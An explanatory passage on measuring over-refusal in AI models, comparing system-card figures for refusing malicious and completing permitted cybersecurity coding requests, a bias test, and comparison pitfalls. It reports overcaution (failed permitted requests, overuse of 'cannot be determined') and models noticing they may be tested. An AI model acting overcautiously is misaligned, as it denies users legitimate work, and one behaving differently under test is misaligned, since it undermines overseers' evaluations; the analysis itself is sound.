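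The change is larger in coding. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones about cybersecurity, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times in Claude Code, its programming tool.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |
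| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |

Sonnet 5 refused far more of the malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 did, but the share of permitted requests it failed to complete roughly tripled, from 2.67% to 8.45%. The increase in failures is less certain because ten attempts at one request aren't ten independent tests. If three or four of the 61 permitted requests went from always succeeding to always failing, that would produce the difference. Nearly ten malicious requests would have to go from never refused to always refused to produce the rise in refusals, so that rise is less likely to be chance.

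The other rows suggest that a model can refuse malicious requests without failing on so many permitted ones. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, and Mythos 5 completed almost every permitted request while refusing only slightly fewer malicious ones. Mythos Preview refused almost none of the harmless requests in the general test but failed on more than a tenth of the permitted coding requests, the worst result of the five. A general test can therefore miss over-refusal in a specialised area, even if all its questions are sensitive.

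Excess caution can also lead to wrong answers, which don't show up in a count of refusals. In one test of social bias, the model reads a short passage about two people and answers a question about them, with "cannot be determined" as one of the options. When the passage made the answer clear, Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.1% of the time and Sonnet 5 only 72.4%. Nearly all of the drop came from Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined" anyway. This looks like a side effect of training the model not to guess from stereotypes, although Anthropic hasn't established the cause.

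### Why two releases can't isolate a patch

Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differ in much more than their safety training, so a change in refusals between them doesn't isolate the effect of a patch. A more capable model may understand harmless requests better and refuse fewer of them, which could hide the patch's effect. For instance, if patches raised over-refusal by 0.5 percentage points while better understanding lowered it by 0.7 points, the over-refusal rate would still fall by 0.2 points.

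Anthropic also updates its test prompts between releases, so an older model's score can differ from one system card to the next, and only figures from the same card are comparable. Even within the Sonnet 5 card, the general refusal rates for Sonnet and Opus models average runs with and without extended reasoning, while those for Fable and Mythos models come only from runs with extended reasoning.

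Sonnet 5 also said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and its internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but even a modest effect could matter when comparing rates of 0.40% and 0.59%.

The updates to Fable 5's filters allow a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic changed the filter and, judging by its announcements, kept the same main model. But it published no false-positive rate for the June update and no rate of missed harmful requests for the August one. A developer could fill these gaps by running the same set of prompts through the system just before and after each patch, and counting fallbacks as well as refusals.
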